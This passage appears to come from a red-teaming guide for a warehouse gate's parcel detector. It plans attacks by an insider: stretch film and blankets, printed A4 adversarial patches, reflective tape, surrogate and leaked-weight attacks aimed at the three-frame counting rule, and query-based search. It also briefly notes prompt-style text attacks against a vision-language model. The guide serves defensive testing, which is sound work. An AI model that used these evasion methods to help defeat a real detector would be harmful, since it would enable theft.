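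**Physical realisability.** The employee can handle parcels but can't reach the cable, so the most important tests use real parcels at the real gate. Before printing anything, the testers try each pattern in recorded video, with random changes of position, angle and brightness, because a pattern that fails there is unlikely to work at the gate. They don't test faint noise added to the video, because anyone who could add it could also play back a recording of an emptier pallet. RAND set such attacks aside for the same reason.

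**Perturbation type.** The testers choose three kinds of change:

- Tricks that need no computation, such as dark stretch film, a blanket or an unusual stacking order. An employee would probably try these first.
- A printed patch no larger than an A4 sheet, because a shipping label of that size attracts no attention. For comparison, they also test a blank sheet and a random pattern of the same size.
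- Shiny tape that reflects the ceiling lights, as a kind of change that the company keeps out of any later training.

They leave out the laser beam because staff at the gate would notice someone pointing a laser at the camera. They also leave out written instructions because this detector does not process text. If the company replaced it with a vision-language model, written instructions would be the first attack to test.

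**Access to the model.** The public base model is the obvious surrogate. MITRE lists collecting public models as a separate technique and notes that organisations often train open-source designs further on their own data. The testers compute one set of labels on the base model as downloaded and another after fine-tuning it on a few hundred phone photos of parcels, which an employee could easily take.

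They compute a third set with the company's own weights, to find out how much harm a leak would do. Under the three-frame rule, the software misses a parcel only if the detector finds it in two or fewer of the 15 frames, so this attack should minimise the parcel's third-highest score across those frames. An AI agent can write much of the code. The testers also run a gradient-free search on the company's copy to check for gradient masking.

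They leave out query attacks that use the gate light, which shows one red or green result per pallet. HopSkipJump needs about 24,000 results, so the attack would take about 120 days if 200 pallets left each day and each carried a new pattern. Each red light would also bring a guard.

The order of the tests takes something from each side:

| Step | Test | Reason for its place | If the attack succeeds |
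|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Film, blankets, stacking and tape at the gate | costs least and is the most likely attack | fix this before paying for further tests |
| 2 | Labels computed with the company's weights, in recorded video | estimates the worst a label could do | guard the weights and go on to step 3 |
| 3 | Labels computed on the two surrogates, in the same video | adds little work after step 2 | assume that an outsider could do it too |
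| 4 | The best labels from steps 2 and 3, printed, with the two comparison sheets | takes the most staff time | retrain the detector on patches and repeat from step 2 |

If the labels in step 2 fail, the testers should remove the size limit and let the pattern cover the whole parcel. If the attack still fails, the fault is probably in their code. They should run step 3 in any case, because a transfer attack can find a weakness that a white-box attack has missed, as happened with the neural ODE defence on RobustBench. If step 2 succeeds and step 3 fails, the secrecy of the weights may be all that protects the gate, and the testers should tell the company so in their report.

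Each pass of a pallet through the gate counts as one trial. After 60 passes with no successes, the testers can be 95% confident that the true success rate for that label is below about 5%, as long as the passes vary as much as ordinary traffic does. They should repeat steps 2 and 3 whenever the company updates the detector, and repeat the gate tests whenever somebody moves the camera or changes the lighting.

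Some results will require a fix outside the model. If a blanket hides a parcel completely, no detector can count it, and adversarial training won't help. A scale in the floor of the gate would register the extra weight.
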